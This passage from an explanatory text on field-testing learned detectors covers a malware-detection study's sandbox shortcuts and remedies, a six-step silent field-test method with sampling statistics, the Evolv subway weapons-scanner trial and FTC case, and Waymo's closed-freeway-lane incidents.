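The detector learned another shortcut, which was to give very short recordings high scores. Many malicious programs stop early when they detect a sandbox, so a short sandbox recording usually comes from malware. On real computers, short recordings are no more likely than others to come from malware. How much this shortcut matters is unclear. For malware families that seem to evade sandboxes, the detection rate was 90% in the sandbox and 20% on real computers, compared with 83% and 23% for other families. But the two figures for real computers come from only 49 and 120 malicious programs, so the difference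 between them could easily be chance.

The harder mix of malware accounts for about 30 of the 76 points that the sandbox-trained detector lost. The other 46 come from the change of machine and from harmless programs that were harder to classify, but the experiments do not show how much each contributed. For the detector trained on real computers, the same 30 points would account for most of the 44-point gap. That comparison is less reliable because this detector learned from about 500 malicious programs, while the sandbox-trained one learned from tens of thousands.

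### What the remedies recovered

Kaya and colleagues first gave the sandbox training data the same mix of malware families as the earlier recordings from real computers, which raised detection from 17% to 20%. When they instead gave every family equal weight, detection fell to 16%. They then trained the detector to treat two sandboxes' recordings of the same program as alike, which brought the rate to 22%.

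For the detector trained on real computers, they combined that method, using recordings from different computers, with softer labels for disputed programs. If d antivirus products flag a program, its label is

label = min((d / 20)^0.75, 1)

A program that ten products flag therefore counts as 0.59 malicious instead of fully malicious, so the detector learns less from labels that may be wrong. Together the two changes raised detection from 49% to 52%. The test had only about 400 malicious programs, and the remedies led to about 20 more detections in the first case and 9 more in the second. The researchers also chose settings using the test data, so some of that gain may be luck.

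More data from real computers helped more. In a separate experiment, detection was 35% with a quarter of the training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. A security company has far more recordings than these researchers had, so its detector may well do better than 49%. But even if each doubling kept adding five or six points, reaching 95% would take hundreds of times as much data, and such gains usually shrink as the data grows.

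None of these figures is the detection rate of a whole security product, because the malware in the study had already passed the vendor's other defences. Suppose those defences catch 95% of all malware. If the behavioural detector catches 17% of the rest, the product catches 95.9% overall, which leaves 415 infections for every 10,000 malicious programs. If the detector catches 49%, the product catches 97.5%, which leaves 255. The study also covers only one vendor's customers in 2018. Two of its researchers, Pierazzi and Cavallaro, also worked on *TESSERACT*, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

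The vendor's data is confidential, but Kaya and colleagues offer to run other developers' detectors on it and report the results. A buyer could ask a detector's developer to accept that offer, though a test on the buyer's own inputs would be more informative.

### Running a field test

A company can test a detector on its own inputs in six steps:

1. Write down the rules in advance: the threshold, the lowest acceptable detection rate, the highest acceptable number of false alarms and the length of the test.
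2. Run the detector silently. It scores real inputs but blocks nothing and alerts nobody, while the existing defences work as usual.
3. Record what the existing defences did with each input. A detector that will work behind them should get a separate score for the inputs they let through.
4. Check the alarms and a random sample of the inputs that raised none. The people who check should not see the detector's scores, which could influence them.
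5. Wait for the labels to settle, then look them up again.
6. Calculate the detection rate and false-alarm rate with their margins of error.

Running a detector silently protects users from a bad detector and leaves the existing defences unchanged, so their results remain comparable. Staff don't see the alarms, so finding out how they will respond requires a second, live trial.

The fifth step takes time because antivirus verdicts are slow to stabilize. Kaya and colleagues labelled their test programs with verdicts from 2022, four years after the recordings. They also compared old and new labels for the training programs from real computers, found 97% agreement, and concluded that wrong labels had little effect. That conclusion is too optimistic because only about 3% of those programs were malicious, so the 3% of labels that disagreed could involve as many programs as the whole malicious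 class.

Stopping rules keep a team from ending the test at a lucky moment, such as an early run without false alarms. A team can still stop early for bad results if it has set the limit beforehand. For example, if the highest acceptable rate averages ten false alarms a week, and the alarms are independent, 20 or more would occur by chance in only about one week in 300.

### The inputs that nobody checks

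Field data comes from the inputs the detector actually faces, but it is biased in other ways. The most serious bias is that people rarely check anything except alarms. A missed attack then stays in the records as a harmless input, and the detector looks better than it is.

Checking a random sample of unflagged inputs corrects this in principle, but attacks are so rare that the sample has to be large. Suppose a trial covers 100,000 inputs and reviewers check 2,000 of them:

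| Group | Inputs | Checked | Malicious among those checked | Estimated malicious in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Unflagged, score just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
| Unflagged, lower score | 97,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated detection rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%. But reviewers found no attacks in only 500 checks of the last group, so by the rule of three, up to 0.6% of that group, or 582 inputs, could still be malicious. The true detection rate could therefore be as low as 12%. To show that the group contains at most 20 attacks, reviewers would have to check about 14,500 of its inputs and find no attacks.

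With a second detector, it takes less work to estimate how many attacks a new detector misses. Suppose the new detector finds 80 malicious inputs and an existing product finds 60, including 50 of the same ones. If the two detectors made their mistakes independently, there would be about 80 × 60 / 50 = 96 attacks in total, so the new detector would have missed about 16. In practice, both are likely to miss the same difficult attacks, so the true total is probably higher. A company can also plant disarmed attacks and count how many the detector catches, but this tests the detector only on the kinds of attack that the company thought of.

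Labels from an existing antivirus product repeat that product's mistakes, as they do in laboratory tests. A short trial may also cover only one wave of attacks or one season's business. Results from one company may not hold at another, just as a model trained on public traffic failed on a campus network.

### Weapons scanners in the New York subway

A 2024 public trial in New York shows how little a field test may reveal about missed attacks. The police tested scanners from the company Evolv at subway stations. According to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), these scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects people carry. The police released the results two months after the trial ended, following repeated requests from City & State (2024).

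According to the statement, reported in ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, the scanners performed 2,749 scans at 20 stations in 30 days and produced 118 false positives, or 4.29% of scans. They found 12 knives and no guns, according to City & State. If each knife came from a separate alarm, about 9% of the alarms were correct.

The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the trial, called it "objectively a failure". Finding no guns does not prove this, because the people scanned may not have been carrying any. Even if the scanners never missed a gun, the result would show only that fewer than about one in 900 of the people scanned had one. Riders could also refuse the search, and the police did not say how many did. The trial had enough scans to measure the false alarm rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, but it did not measure the detection rate,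 because the statement gave no count of missed weapons.

In November 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Evolv, whose weapons scanners were used in more than 800 schools, of deceiving customers. Evolv had advertised that its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items and work more accurately than metal detectors. The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in schools while flagging laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022, one scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, which someone used to stab a student. School officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate rose to 50%.

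The case also concerned a test that Evolv had advertised as fully independent. Evolv allegedly helped the testers design the experiment and worked with them to remove negative findings from the report, according to Ferguson's summary. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, cites a private report by the same testers in which the scanners missed large knives 42% of the time and detected certain pistols only 92% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask who designed a field test and who could edit the report, and read the full report.

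Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) requires the company to have reliable evidence for any future claim about detection or false alarms. Some schools could cancel their contracts, but not those that had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days. The order does not explain this exception, but presumably those schools had a chance to see what they were buying. However, they would have learned far more about false alarms than about missed weapons from a month of ordinary use.

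### Driverless taxis and closed freeway lanes

Even a much longer field record can miss rare failures. One of the largest public records of a learned system in use comes from Waymo's taxis, though they are not security detectors. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer serious injury crashes.

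Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the government and adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large benefit. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes across four markets between 2021 and 2024. That figure is an average, and in Austin, one of the four markets, Waymo's cars had a higher rate of these crashes than human drivers.

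In November 2025, Waymo began offering driverless rides on freeways, where "the edge cases are different", according to its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana (quoted in Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Construction zones were one of them. Waymo's chronology for *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix in April 2026. On May 18, seven more drove between cones into active construction lanes near San Francisco. Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to return to freeways on June 25.

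The problem came back. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since October 1. Three did so on November 9, three days after Waymo changed its operations to keep cars away from closures. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways on November 11 and that Waymo suspended freeway rides nationwide. Waymo said that the recent construction-zone incidents in California had caused no injuries or collisions. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo then recalled the software but had no remedy ready. Waymo attributed the closed-lane entries to unusual circumstances, which does not establish whether the cars failed to detect the closures or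 detected them and responded wrongly.

The crash figures could not have revealed this problem, because a car that drives past road workers without hitting anyone adds nothing to the count. The figures for human drivers also exclude freeways. Even if the incidents had caused ten more injury crashes, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%, because ordinary driving makes up most of the total.

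The incidents do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, who also enter closed lanes by mistake. To judge that, one would need to know what share of closures the cars handled correctly and what share people do. Counting closures would also help to test a software update. By the rule of three, the cars would need to handle about 3,000 closures without an error to show that the update had brought their error rate below one in 1,000.
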